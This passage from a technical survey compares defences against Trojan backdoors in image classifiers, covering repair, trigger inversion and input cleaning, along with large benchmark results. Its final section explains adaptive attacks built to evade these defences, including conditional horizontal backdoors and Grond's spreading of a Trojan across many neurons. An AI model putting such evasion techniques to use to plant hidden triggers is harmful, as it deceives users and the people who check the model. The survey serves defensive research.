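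A defence's assumptions about the attack can be as restrictive as the access it requires. Neural Cleanse assumes that most labels are not targets. Zeng and colleagues tested an "all-to-all" Trojan, which shifts every class to the next one and so makes every label a target. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reduced the Trojan's ASR only from 85.0% to 82.9%, and TABOR detected no trigger. I-BAU, which does not identify a target label, reduced the ASR to 10.5%, but clean accuracy fell by six points.

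### How much clean data, and where it comes from

Correction and unlearning both need images that the defender trusts, usually with correct labels. Zeng and colleagues tested repairs with fewer and fewer of these images on a CIFAR-10 network with the Trojan Watermark trigger. Before any repair, the network's clean accuracy was 84.9% and its ASR was almost 100%. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR after each repair.

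| Method | 2,500 clean images | 500 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 81.4% / 99.6% | 78.1% / 85.7% | 73.0% / 97.8% |
| NAD | 46.8% / 7.1% | 38.5% / 9.1% | 36.1% / 5.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 78.4% / 6.5% | 78.2% / 25.7% | 84.1% / 99.9% |
| TABOR | 80.2% / 33.4% | 77.0% / 21.9% | 83.5% / 99.7% |
| I-BAU | 82.2% / 7.0% | 80.1% / 5.2% | 76.9% / 4.0% |

With 100 images, Neural Cleanse and TABOR left accuracy almost unchanged but did not remove the Trojan. NAD removed the Trojan but ruined the classifier's accuracy. A defender who can measure only accuracy would notice the damage from NAD but might think the other two methods had worked.

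NAD did far better in its designers' own tests, where average accuracy stayed above 80%. Zeng and colleagues attributed its poor results on traffic signs to the random flipping of images during fine-tuning, which is harmless for most photographs but can change the meaning of a traffic sign. The choice of training settings can therefore reduce accuracy as much as a shortage of data.

Some methods need very few images. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing* (2024) edits the model directly, without the repeated gradient calculations of ordinary training, and recommends at least four samples. With only two samples, the attack success rate stayed exceptionally high.

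The origin of the images matters as well as their number. In most tests of repair methods, the clean images come from the same collection as the training data, but a defender with a downloaded model may have nothing so similar. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared five sources:

- Seen images, which are clean examples from the training data itself. The experimenters knew exactly which examples the attacker had poisoned, which a real defender would not.
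- Reserved images, from the 5% of the original collection that they had kept out of training.
- Brightness-shifted images, which imitate pictures taken in different light.
- Synthetic images from generative models.
- External images, which for CIFAR-10 were shrunken photographs from ImageNet.

They kept the amount fixed at 5% of the original training set, so that only the source varied. Their tests covered seven attacks, each with 10% of the training data poisoned, and seven repair methods, and they ran each experiment five times. The table gives clean accuracy after repair for a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets Trojan.

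| Method | Reserved | Brightness-shifted | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 88.7% | 88.2% | 86.2% | 76.4% |
| ANP | 89.0% | 86.9% | 88.4% | 82.7% |
| FT-SAM | 90.2% | 89.7% | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| FST | 86.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 77.6% |
| SAU | 86.8% | 87.6% | 88.5% | 79.9% |

Every repair in the table left an ASR below 3.3%, so the source of the images mainly affected accuracy. Replacing reserved images with external ones lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points. ANP lost the least, and Wei and colleagues found more generally that methods making limited changes to the network are less sensitive to the data than fine-tuning is.

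Synthetic images did little harm on CIFAR-10 but much more on harder tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, FT-SAM with synthetic images left clean accuracy at 15%, 19% and 22% for three attacks. Zhu and colleagues had measured an average of 52% for the same method with genuine images. The ASR in the synthetic tests was below 2%, but a low ASR is little evidence of a useful defence when the network gets most images wrong. Generated images may therefore not be adequate substitutes for real ones when the defender has a specialised model with many classes.

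Seen images preserved accuracy best but sometimes failed to remove the Trojan. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on them failed against the Blended attack. Unfamiliar images move the weights further, which disturbs both the Trojan and the ordinary task. They may also happen to contain something like the trigger. In the toy network, training on an external A image with two bright corners would lower the weight on h.

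Wei and colleagues propose a way to make unfamiliar images more useful, called Guided Input Calibration. Before the repair, it adds a small change ε to each image x, with label y, choosing ε to minimise

- the Trojaned network's loss for the label y on x + ε, with no pixel changing by more than 0.1

The adjusted images look more like the training data to the network. Adjusting external images raised accuracy from 76.4% to 85.1% after fine-tuning and from 79.7% to 87.0% after FT-SAM. The attack success rate changed by less than one percentage point in both cases.

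When a Trojaned network guides the choice of training images, the easiest way to make it more confident of the target label might be to add the trigger. The limit on ε guards against this. In the toy network, a dark corner could brighten only to 0.1, far too little to raise h above zero. A faint trigger spread over the whole image could fit within the limit, but Wei and colleagues found no sign of trigger patterns in the adjusted images. The method still needs images that have something in common with the original task.

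Input cleaners need less from the defender. Februus learns mostly from unlabelled images, and SemPurify needs no images from the task at all.

### Paying once or paying for every input

A repair costs computing time once, whereas a cleaner costs time on every input. The following sum is an illustration with invented figures, not a measurement. Suppose that a network has 1,000 labels and that searching for a trigger takes one minute per label:

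- 1,000 labels × 1 minute = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, once

Now suppose that a cleaner adds 20 milliseconds to each query and that the system answers 10 million queries a day:

- 10,000,000 × 0.02 seconds = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 machine-hours, every day

After 3 million queries, the cleaner has used as much computing time as the search. This system reaches that number in about seven hours, but a system with 1,000 queries a day would take more than eight years. The number of queries therefore matters more than the speed of either method. The cleaner also makes users wait on every query, whereas the search causes no wait if it finishes before the system goes into service.

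The reported search times vary much more than these figures suggest. Wang, Yao and colleagues searched a face recogniser with 1,283 labels in 5.2 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), or 14.6 seconds per label. They estimate that a full search of the two Trojan Attack networks, which were larger and had 2,622 labels, could take up to 17 days, or more than nine minutes per label.

The search can also be shortened, because its first few steps find roughly the right trigger and the rest refine it. A faster version stops every search early, then runs the full search only for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and for 100 random labels, which are used to estimate what a normal mask looks like. It took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2, identified the same infected label with an almost identical anomaly index, and raised 9 false alarms instead of 23.

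The shortcut would not be enough for a trigger that works only on images from one class. Covering every pair of source and target labels in this face recogniser would take about 1.6 million searches, or nine months on one GPU at 14.6 seconds each.

Zeng and colleagues timed how long each method took to bring the attack success rate (ASR) below 20%, and averaged the times over attacks with one trigger and one target label.

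| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | Traffic signs (43 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 7 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Fine-Pruning | 45 seconds | 84 seconds |
| NAD | 80 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Neural Cleanse | 6.4 minutes | 31 minutes |
| TABOR | 19 minutes | 59 minutes |

The two inversion methods slow down most on traffic signs, which have more labels to search, while the other methods' times depend little on the number of labels. All of these times are optimistic, because a defender can't see when the attack success rate (ASR) falls below 20% and so doesn't know when to stop. Fine-Pruning's 45 seconds probably describes only the cases in which it worked, because it left an ASR of at least 89% for six of the seven triggers in the same paper's main CIFAR-10 tests.

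Doan and colleagues found that Februus, one of the input cleaners, adds 6 to 8 milliseconds per image for small photographs and traffic signs, and 30 milliseconds for faces. They give 100 milliseconds as an acceptable delay for self-driving cars, so even the slowest case would leave 70 milliseconds for other work.

Cleaners that use large generative models are much slower. Yu and colleagues used an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, to time six cleaners on 50 images of 256 by 256 pixels. The last column of the table extends their figures to 10 million images a day, assuming each GPU handles one image at a time and is never idle.

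| Cleaner | Seconds per image | Peak GPU memory | GPUs for 10 million images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 0.005 | 0.1 GB | 1 |
| BDMAE | 0.21 | 0.5 GB | 24 |
| SemPurify | 0.51 | 5.8 GB | 59 |
| ZIP | 1.04 | 1.6 GB | 121 |
| SampDetox | 12.2 | 1.7 GB | 1,414 |
| DataElixir | 15.3 | 1.6 GB | 1,770 |

Processing images in batches would probably reduce these numbers, but not enough to make the slowest cleaners practical for a busy service. ShrinkPad is fast enough for almost any use but does the most damage to small images. DataElixir is the slowest, even though it cleans only the images it flags as suspicious, because detection also takes time. Yu and colleagues consider SemPurify's half a second suitable for deployment. That may suit a website that sorts photographs, but it is five times the delay that Doan and colleagues consider acceptable in a car.

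### What a small loss of accuracy can hide

A repair that lowers clean accuracy by one point sounds harmless, but that point is an average over all classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured whether each class kept the accuracy it had before the repair. For each class c, they calculated

- loss for class c = accuracy before repair − accuracy after repair, or zero if accuracy rose

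Overall accuracy can hide these losses. In a network with 100 equally common classes, a class that loses 50 percentage points lowers overall accuracy by only half a point. If another class gains 50 points, overall accuracy does not change.

One study tested six repair methods on three image datasets against BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware, an attack whose trigger differs from image to image. Each method had a trusted clean set equal in size to 5% of the training data. For each method, the study selected the version of the network with the highest overall accuracy among those with an attack success rate of at most 10%, and only then looked at individual classes.

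The table gives the results for the BadNets attack. The first number is the change in overall clean accuracy and the second is the loss in the worst-affected class, both in percentage points. D3 is a fine-tuning method that pushes the weights away from their Trojaned values.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.6 / 2.6 | −0.6 / 13.7 | +0.5 / 7.5 |
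| Fine-Pruning | 0.0 / 1.6 | −0.6 / 16.0 | +0.9 / 10.7 |
| NAD | −6.7 / 18.0 | −9.0 / 30.3 | +0.3 / 10.2 |
| ANP | −1.2 / 15.5 | −1.9 / 52.0 | −0.3 / 7.1 |
| I-BAU | −2.3 / 9.2 | −4.6 / 29.0 | −1.0 / 29.4 |
| D3 | −0.6 / 3.8 | −7.7 / 29.7 | +0.4 / 17.2 |

On CIFAR-100, ANP lowered overall accuracy by less than two points, but accuracy on one class fell by 52 points. A class can lose accuracy even when overall accuracy rises. When D3 repaired a CIFAR-100 network infected with the Input-Aware Trojan, the ASR fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.7 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 25 points.

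Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the worst result out of 100 classes will usually look bad even if a repair does no systematic harm. Chance can't plausibly explain a loss of 52 points, or the 24 to 26 points that one class lost in each of three repetitions of the D3 repair.

The 52-point loss was in the attacker's target class, which was the worst affected in all three repetitions. This fits how ANP works. If the neurons that carry the Trojan also help the network recognise genuine members of the target class, deleting them harms that class.

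But checking only the target class isn't enough, even if the defender knows which one it is. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the target was never the worst-affected class. Different methods also harmed different classes. For each pair of methods, Song and colleagues divided the number of worst-affected classes in both sets by the number in either. The median was 0.22, where 1 would mean identical sets.

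A defender should compare the accuracy of every class before and after a repair, because in a traffic-sign classifier one of those classes might be the stop sign. This requires enough labelled images of each class. The test still misses some changes, because a class can keep the same accuracy while the network starts getting different images wrong.

Song and colleagues chose each repaired network using its attack success rate (ASR), which a real defender couldn't do. Even with this advantage, fine-tuning and NAD never reduced the ASR of the Input-Aware attack to 10% in their main tests. A defender who doesn't know the ASR might stop a repair too early and leave the Trojan, or continue too long and lose more accuracy.

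### Repairing a network that never had a Trojan

Most of the accuracy losses above were measured on networks that experimenters had planted Trojans in, but a defender who repairs every downloaded network as a precaution may mostly be repairing clean ones. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) tested several repairs on a ResNet-18 trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images.

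| Method | Loss of accuracy on a clean network |
|---|---|
| ANP | 18.8 points |
| I-BAU | 6.8 points |
| ARGD, the successor to NAD | 3.4 points |
| NAD | Almost none |

ANP's designers had measured a loss of only 1.5 points on Trojaned networks. In a clean network, the sensitive neurons that ANP prunes may all be useful, which could explain the difference. The settings may also have been unsuitable for this network. NAD did little harm, but in the same paper's tests it was not effective enough on networks that did have a Trojan.

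Neural Cleanse and BNA, the paper's own method, test for a Trojan before changing anything. They found none in the clean network, so they left it unchanged and its accuracy stayed the same. This advantage of reversing the trigger doesn't appear in comparisons on Trojaned networks.

Suppose, for example, that 10 out of 1,000 downloaded networks have a Trojan. Repairing all 1,000 with I-BAU would lower the accuracy of the 990 clean networks by about 7 points each. If only the networks flagged by a detector were repaired, and it wrongly flagged 5% of clean networks, about 50 clean networks would lose accuracy. But if the detector also missed one Trojan in ten, one Trojaned network would go into use without a repair. Whether it is better to repair only the flagged networks depends on how much damage that Trojan could do.

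False alarms need not do much harm. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that the labels their method wrongly flagged were easier to attack than the others. In the face recogniser with 23 wrongly flagged labels, they repaired all the flagged labels together without reducing accuracy on clean inputs.

A defender who keeps a copy of the original network can return to it if a repair lowers clean accuracy too much. An input cleaner is even easier to remove because it leaves the network unchanged. While it is in use, however, it slows every query to a clean network and somewhat reduces that network's accuracy.

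## How do the strategies compare when tested on the same models?

Most of the scores so far come from researchers testing their own methods on networks and attacks they chose. A defender choosing between the three strategies would learn more from a test of all three on the same Trojaned networks, with the same clean images. The small 2017 test on handwritten digits compared two of the three this way. Much larger comparisons have appeared since, but the main ones either leave out input cleaning or give no score for it.

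### What defence papers usually measure

Abad and colleagues reviewed how defences were tested in 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, both easy image collections. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The five attacks used most often in the papers all date from 2021 or earlier.

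Many papers also reported incomplete results. About 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported an attack success rate (ASR), but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. Without clean accuracy, a low ASR may only mean that the repair ruined the network. About 5% of the papers reported a running time.

### The same default settings on small and large datasets

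Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and ImageNet-1K, using three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. They tested five attacks: the BadNets patch, Blended, the WaNet warp, AdvDoor (which uses one adversarial pattern as its trigger) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data, though Narcissus could not reach the higher rates because it alters only images of the target class, and each class makes up just 1% of CIFAR-100. They also applied the defences to networks without a Trojan.

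The study gives the number of defences as 16 in one place and 15 in another. They include two repair methods described earlier, NAD and I-BAU, and three methods that search for triggers, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN. None of the defences cleans inputs. Every defence ran with its designers' default settings.

The table gives averages for NAD, I-BAU and a third method, Metasift. Where it shows two figures, the first is the ASR and the second is clean accuracy, both in percent. With no attack and no defence, the four networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

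| Method | CIFAR-100, 5% poisoned | CIFAR-100, no Trojan | ImageNet-1K, 5% poisoned | ImageNet-1K, no Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 20.5 / 61.8 | 68.3 | 50.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 |
| I-BAU | 25.9 / 38.6 | 39.6 | 4.4 / 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Metasift | 47.5 / 12.2 | 12.6 | 0.5 / 71.1 | 70.9 |

NAD was one of the two best methods on the smaller datasets. On MNIST, it left an ASR of roughly 10% to 18% and kept accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-100, its average combines very different results for different attacks. It cut the ASR of simpler triggers to 1% or less, with accuracy between 60% and 70%, but Narcissus was much harder to remove.

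On ImageNet-1K, both repairs reduced the network's accuracy to 0.1%, which is what it would get by guessing among 1,000 categories. A network this damaged may give every image the same label, which produces an ASR of 100% if that label is the target and 0% if it isn't. NAD's ASR of 50% could be the average of an even mixture of the two, and probably doesn't mean that half of the triggers still worked. NAD left accuracy just as low in networks that had never had a Trojan, so the attack did not cause the damage.

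Abad and colleagues accept that using default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are, but argue that the defaults are still the fairest and most realistic choice. This is convincing for the ASR, since a defender can't tune a method on it. But a defender can measure clean accuracy, and anyone who saw it fall from 69% to 0.1% would discard the result and try a gentler setting. The experiments therefore show that NAD and I-BAU are unsafe on a large dataset without adjustment, but not that they can't work there.

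The averages also leave out runs that failed. Several runs on ImageNet-1K hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. The 2,798 successful runs, not counting Neural Cleanse and UNICORN, took over 170 days of computing. In ten repeats of one BadNets test, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A ranking based on a single run can therefore be misleading because of chance.

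Each defence's dependence on the dataset was measured as the average distance between its ASR on each dataset and its mean ASR over all of them. A defence with ASRs of 0%, 30% and 60% on three datasets would score 20, and one with the same ASR on every dataset would score 0. I-BAU was among the most consistent defences by this measure, but its ASR on ImageNet-1K was low because the network had stopped working. A low score is therefore not enough reason to choose a defence.

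Metasift was the only method that kept both a low ASR and useful accuracy on ImageNet-1K, the largest dataset. It belongs to none of the three strategies because it picks out a clean subset of the training data before training, so someone who buys a finished network can't use it. It also isn't reliable in general, since its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was below 13% even without an attack.

### Trigger inversion in the same study

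The study tested Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN only as detectors. The experimenters poisoned ten models in each setting and counted how many each method identified. All three generally detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks across different networks but missed successful Narcissus attacks. They did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. UNICORN could not process MNIST's greyscale images without modification.

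Narcissus was therefore difficult for both repair and inversion, which matters to a defender who hopes that one strategy will work where the other fails. But the test did not measure what happens after a successful detection, because nobody used the recovered triggers to repair the networks. It also included only poisoned models, so it could not measure the rate of false alarms.

### BackdoorBench: equal data for correction and reversing

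A second large comparison, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), did use a trigger search for repair. It built shared software to run many attacks and defences under one procedure. It tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, using four types of network and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, for a total of 11,492 combinations of attack, defence and setting. The journal version, published in August 2025, has the same total.

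Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse all received clean images equal to 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, all four worked poorly at similar poisoning rates. As the poisoning rate increased, the attack success rate after repair rose and then fell sharply.

Wu and colleagues examined one clean-label attack to find out why. With 5% poisoning, the Trojaned network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so further training hardly changed it. With 10% poisoning, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed its neurons much more. Min and colleagues had also found that lightly poisoned networks are harder to fine-tune.

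Neural Cleanse should depend less on this effect, because it trains on images that carry the recovered trigger as well as on clean ones. But it followed the same pattern, which suggests that the triggers it recovered often added little to ordinary fine-tuning. Many of the 12 attacks use warps, faint blends or patterns that differ between images, and a mask with a fixed pattern describes these badly. On these attacks, the choice between correction and reversing may matter less than for a simple patch.

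Most defences removed BadNets easily, but Blended was hard to remove on all four datasets, though both attacks date from 2017. Scores were considerably lower on Tiny ImageNet, much as they were on ImageNet-1K in Abad and colleagues' tests. A defence that has beaten only BadNets on CIFAR-10 has therefore passed about the easiest test available.

The benchmark also measured how often a repaired network gives the correct answer on triggered images. The share of images that receive neither the attacker's label nor the correct one was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 categories), followed by traffic signs (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). Restoring the correct answer therefore seems to get harder as the number of categories grows.

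Several methods depended heavily on their settings. For ANP, the pruning setting strongly affected both the ASR and clean accuracy. For NAD, a heavy weight on matching the attention maps reduced accuracy, while a light one failed to remove Blended. Changing I-BAU's main setting made little difference on CIFAR-10, but its defaults halved accuracy on CIFAR-100 in the other study, so a method that is insensitive to its settings on one dataset may still need different settings on another.

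Input cleaning is missing here too. BackdoorBench's public list of methods includes STRIP, SentiNet and TeCo, which work on inputs while the network is in use, but they detect triggered images instead of cleaning them. BackdoorBench also includes NAB, which tries to recover the correct answer on triggered images. However, Wu and colleagues list NAB among defences that also act during training, so a buyer couldn't simply put it in front of a finished network as a cleaner.

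### Putting the Trojan and the accuracy into one number

A ranking needs some way to weigh a lower ASR against lost accuracy. TrojAI's fidelity score, as Reese and colleagues define it, multiplies the fraction of the ASR removed by the fraction of accuracy kept. Suppose a repair lowers the ASR from 0.95 to 0.10 and clean accuracy from 0.92 to 0.88:

- fraction of the ASR removed = (0.95 − 0.10) ÷ 0.95 = 0.895
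- fraction of accuracy kept = 0.88 ÷ 0.92 = 0.957
- fidelity = 0.895 × 0.957 = 0.856, or about 0.86

For a network that never had a Trojan, TrojAI sets the first fraction to 1, so the score is the fraction of accuracy kept. A method therefore loses points for damaging clean networks, which most academic tests don't measure.

BackdoorBench uses a different score, the defence effectiveness rate (DER):

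- DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) ÷ 2

It treats a rise in a figure as a fall of zero. The table applies both formulas to four hypothetical repairs of the same network, which starts with an ASR of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.92.

| Repair | ASR after | Accuracy after | Fidelity | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.856 | 0.905 |
| Trojan removed, some accuracy lost | 0 | 0.79 | 0.859 | 0.910 |
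| Trojan removed, network ruined | 0 | 0.10 | 0.109 | 0.565 |
| Nothing changed | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.500 |

A ruined network lowers fidelity much more than DER, because fidelity multiplies by a small fraction while DER subtracts. Under DER, a repair that makes the network useless scores only 0.34 less than a good one. But the first two repairs have almost the same fidelity score, even though they would suit different users. Someone guarding a building might accept 0.79 accuracy to remove the Trojan, while someone sorting holiday photographs probably would not.

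Neither score counts correct answers on triggered images. BackdoorBench has a separate score that does, using the gain in accuracy on those images instead of the fall in ASR.

### TrojAI's image mitigation track

In June 2024, TrojAI opened a track for repairing image classifiers. The evaluators supplied the classifiers and withheld the clean and triggered test images. Teams could return changed weights or add steps that process inputs and outputs, so in principle the format allows all three strategies to be compared.

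The strongest published results came from SRI's Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA). For each incoming image, a second neural network examines the classifier's activations for that image and for up to 300 reference images, which show how the classifier normally behaves. One version determines whether to refuse the image. The other corrects the activations, and the classifier uses the corrected values to finish computing its answer. In the toy network, PSMA could detect that h is 1 for a triggered image but 0 for every reference image, and reset it to 0.

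SRI trained PSMA on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, 144 of which had Trojans with patch triggers. The classifiers had different architectures and recognised different sets of signs. For each one, the training used up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images. The numbering of a classifier's neurons and the order of the reference images are arbitrary. SRI designed PSMA so that neither makes a difference, which lets it learn from a fairly small number of classifiers.

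| Method | ASR after | Clean accuracy, Trojaned networks | Clean accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, refusing images | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give 0.97 for the last method in their table but 0.94 in their text. The other columns suggest that 0.94 is right. If every network started with an accuracy of 1, every Trojan started with an ASR of 1, and half of the networks had Trojans, the average fidelity would be

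- (0.93 × 0.96 + 0.98) ÷ 2 = 0.94

The same calculation gives 0.52 for pruning and 0.79 for refusing images, which match the table. Either figure would leave the ranking unchanged.

The gap between 0.52 and 0.94 doesn't show that correcting the model is a poor strategy, because simple weight pruning is one of its weakest forms and the table doesn't include fine-tuning, FT-SAM or any repair that uses a recovered trigger. PSMA also had the unusual advantage of learning from 144 networks with known Trojans and examples of their triggers. The result is good evidence that a defender who can collect such examples should use them, but it is less informative for a defender with one downloaded network and an unknown kind of trigger.

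The better version of PSMA changes neither the classifier's weights nor its inputs, so it doesn't fit any of the three strategies. In practice it resembles bypassing, because it has to run on every query and leaves the Trojan in the weights.

SRI also tested how much PSMA depends on its reference images, using networks from an earlier TrojAI round. The version that rejects images made the right decision 81% of the time with one reference image, 87% with 10, 89% with 100 and 90% with 300, so a defender with only ten suitable images would lose little accuracy. The source of the images mattered more, as shown by these results for the version that corrects activations.

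| Reference images | ASR after | Clean accuracy, Trojaned networks | Clean accuracy, clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from the same task | 17.8% | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| 300 from a different task | 29.0% | 90.2% | 91.2% |
| 295 clean and 5 poisoned, with poisoned ones also in training | 19.8% | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| 295 clean and 5 poisoned, without preparation | 25.7% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

Five poisoned images among 300 raised the ASR by eight percentage points, but only by two if PSMA had been trained with poisoned reference images. Clean accuracy barely changed in either case, so a defender would have no warning that some of the references were poisoned. Reese and colleagues put the ASR with unsuitable references at 20% to 25%, which fits the poisoned sets but not the 29% for images from a different task. Even with ideal references, the ASR was 17.8% here, compared with 7% in the June 2024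 track, so PSMA's performance varies between sets of networks.

The Boston University team's blurring method was also part of this track, but it has no published score, so it can't be compared with the other methods. Reese and colleagues also give no score for the team's second method, which looks for triggered images by switching off random neurons and measuring how much the classifier's confidence changes.

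### What can still be concluded without a three-way test

None of these comparisons tests correction, reversing and bypassing on the same models with the same clean data, though other studies may have. Wu and colleagues name TrojanZoo, an earlier benchmark with 8 attacks and 14 defences, as the closest to their own benchmark, and it is a natural place to look for a broader test.

The comparison between correction and reversing has the strongest evidence, because several experiments give both strategies the same images. The results don't favour either strategy in general, and methods within a strategy can differ more than the strategies do. On CIFAR-100, for example, NAD and I-BAU left similar attack success rates, but NAD kept over 20 points more accuracy. Both methods did much worse on a larger dataset. A defender who has chosen a strategy therefore still needs to test the particular method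 on a network and dataset like their own.

Bypassing can be compared with the other strategies only across separate experiments. On German traffic signs, SemPurify and the repair by Iwahana and colleagues left the same average attack success rate, but SemPurify lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points and the repair by only 0.3. The attacks and networks differed, so these figures aren't enough to rank the two methods, though they fit the general pattern that repairs with suitable clean data lower accuracy less than cleaning every image does.

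SemPurify needs no clean images, so a test that gave every method the same 5% would hide this advantage. A fair three-way test would need to repeat the comparison with several amounts of clean data, starting from none, and measure the computing time for each query, which tables of ASR and accuracy leave out.

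## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

Most of the scores so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the defence under test. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the Trojan to evade it, for example by adding decoy neurons that defeat simple pruning. Each defence assumes something about what a Trojan looks like, and an attacker can find out which assumption to break by reading the paper that introduced the defence.

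How easily an attacker can break a defence depends on what they control. A data poisoner can change only a small part of the training data, so they choose the trigger and the labels but not how the network stores the Trojan. A supply-chain attacker trains the whole network or edits its weights before delivery, so they can also shape its internal values. Either may know the defender's algorithm, though usually not which clean images the defender will use. Some attackers also have access after the repair, and may be able to query the repaired network or slip a few examples into data that someone later uses to train it.

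### Triggers that the search does not expect

Neural Cleanse assumes that one small pattern works on nearly every image. Two supply-chain attacks break this assumption. Input-Aware varies its trigger between images, and WaNet warps the whole image.

Test results differ on how much this weakens Neural Cleanse. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.9% for WaNet both before and after the repair, which suggests that Neural Cleanse found no Trojan and changed nothing. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured only 11.4% for WaNet after the same repair. In both tests, Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of Input-Aware to below 3%. A trigger that varies between images can therefore still leave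 the network open to a fixed pattern that Neural Cleanse can find and unlearn.

Defenders responded by searching the network's features instead of the image's pixels. Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, note that triggers invisible in the image can stand out more inside the network than a visible patch does. They suggest that an attack that changes the pixels less needs more influential features to succeed.

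Attackers who poison the training data can also try to blur this difference. Two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, include some triggered images with correct labels, vary the trigger during training, and use a stronger version of it later. This makes the Trojan less reliable, with an ASR of 85% to 88% in the 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues. BTI-DBF, which searches for the trigger by separating benign features from the rest, reduced the ASR to 30% for Adap-Blend and 17% for Adap-Patch. However, Xu and Koffas list BTI-DBF among the methods that remove Adap-Blend thoroughly.

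An attacker can also plant several triggers for one label. Repeated searches can find them one after another, as the earlier test with nine triggers showed, so this mainly slows the defender down. A Trojan that makes every label a target is harder to handle. Xu and Koffas classify Neural Cleanse, TABOR, FeatureRE and UNICORN as unable to handle such a Trojan, and BTI-DBF as able to.

The horizontal class backdoor exploits a less obvious assumption, that the trigger works on every image of a class. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, designed a Trojan that needs both the trigger and an innocuous feature, meaning one unrelated to the network's task. For example, sunglasses might make a face recogniser identify the wearer as an administrator only if the wearer is smiling.

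The toy network can show why this misleads a search. Suppose the image has a seventeenth pixel that is bright only in rain, and the Trojan neuron becomes

- h = max(0, corner1 + corner2 + rain − 2)

Lighting both corners now changes the answer only on rainy A images. If one image in five is rainy, this falls far short of the 99% success rate that Neural Cleanse requires. The search could also light the rain pixel and recover a three-pixel pattern. But real rain or a real smile covers many pixels, and a pattern that imitates either would need a much larger mask, so the target label might no longer look unusual.

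Ma and colleagues tested this Trojan against 11 defences, including Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning, NAD and Februus, and none was robust. Their trigger was a white square in a fixed corner, which is about the easiest kind to find, so the extra condition must account for the result. They attribute it to the defences' reliance on statistics about whole classes. This explanation fits Neural Cleanse well but Februus less well, because Februus treats each image separately. Either kind of attacker can plant this Trojan, because it only requires choosing carefully which images to poison.

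### Hiding the Trojan from a repair

A supply-chain attacker can train the model with a penalty for differences between the internal values that triggered and clean inputs produce. Tan and Shokri proposed this kind of training, which makes triggered and clean inputs look alike inside the network. It targets any defence that looks for a separate group of Trojan features.

Xu and Koffas tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that even Trojans with well-hidden features left traces in the weights. A few prominent neurons carried most of the Trojan, and repairs that examine the weights, such as pruning sensitive neurons, could remove it. They then designed an attack, Grond, to avoid leaving such traces. Its trigger is a faint change to the whole image. During training, Grond repeatedly weakens the neurons that contribute most to the Trojan, which spreads the Trojan over many others.

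In the toy network, an attacker could replace the term 20h with 20 separate neurons, each adding h with a weight of 1, so that no single weight would be larger than those on the useful pixels. A defender would have to remove 14 of the 20 neurons before the network classified a triggered A image correctly. These neurons would still be dormant on clean images, so pruning by activation would find them all. In a real network, neurons that each implement a small part of the Trojan can also contribute to the ordinary task, and removing many of them lowers clean accuracy.

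Grond survived four pruning and five fine-tuning defences better than all 12 earlier attacks it was compared with, in tests on two standard image collections and a subset of ImageNet. It also resisted five methods for detecting a Trojaned model. Adding its spreading step to most of the common attacks made them harder to remove. These results come from Grond's designers. The method requires control of the training, so an attacker who can only poison the data cannot use it.

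### Trojans wired into the architecture

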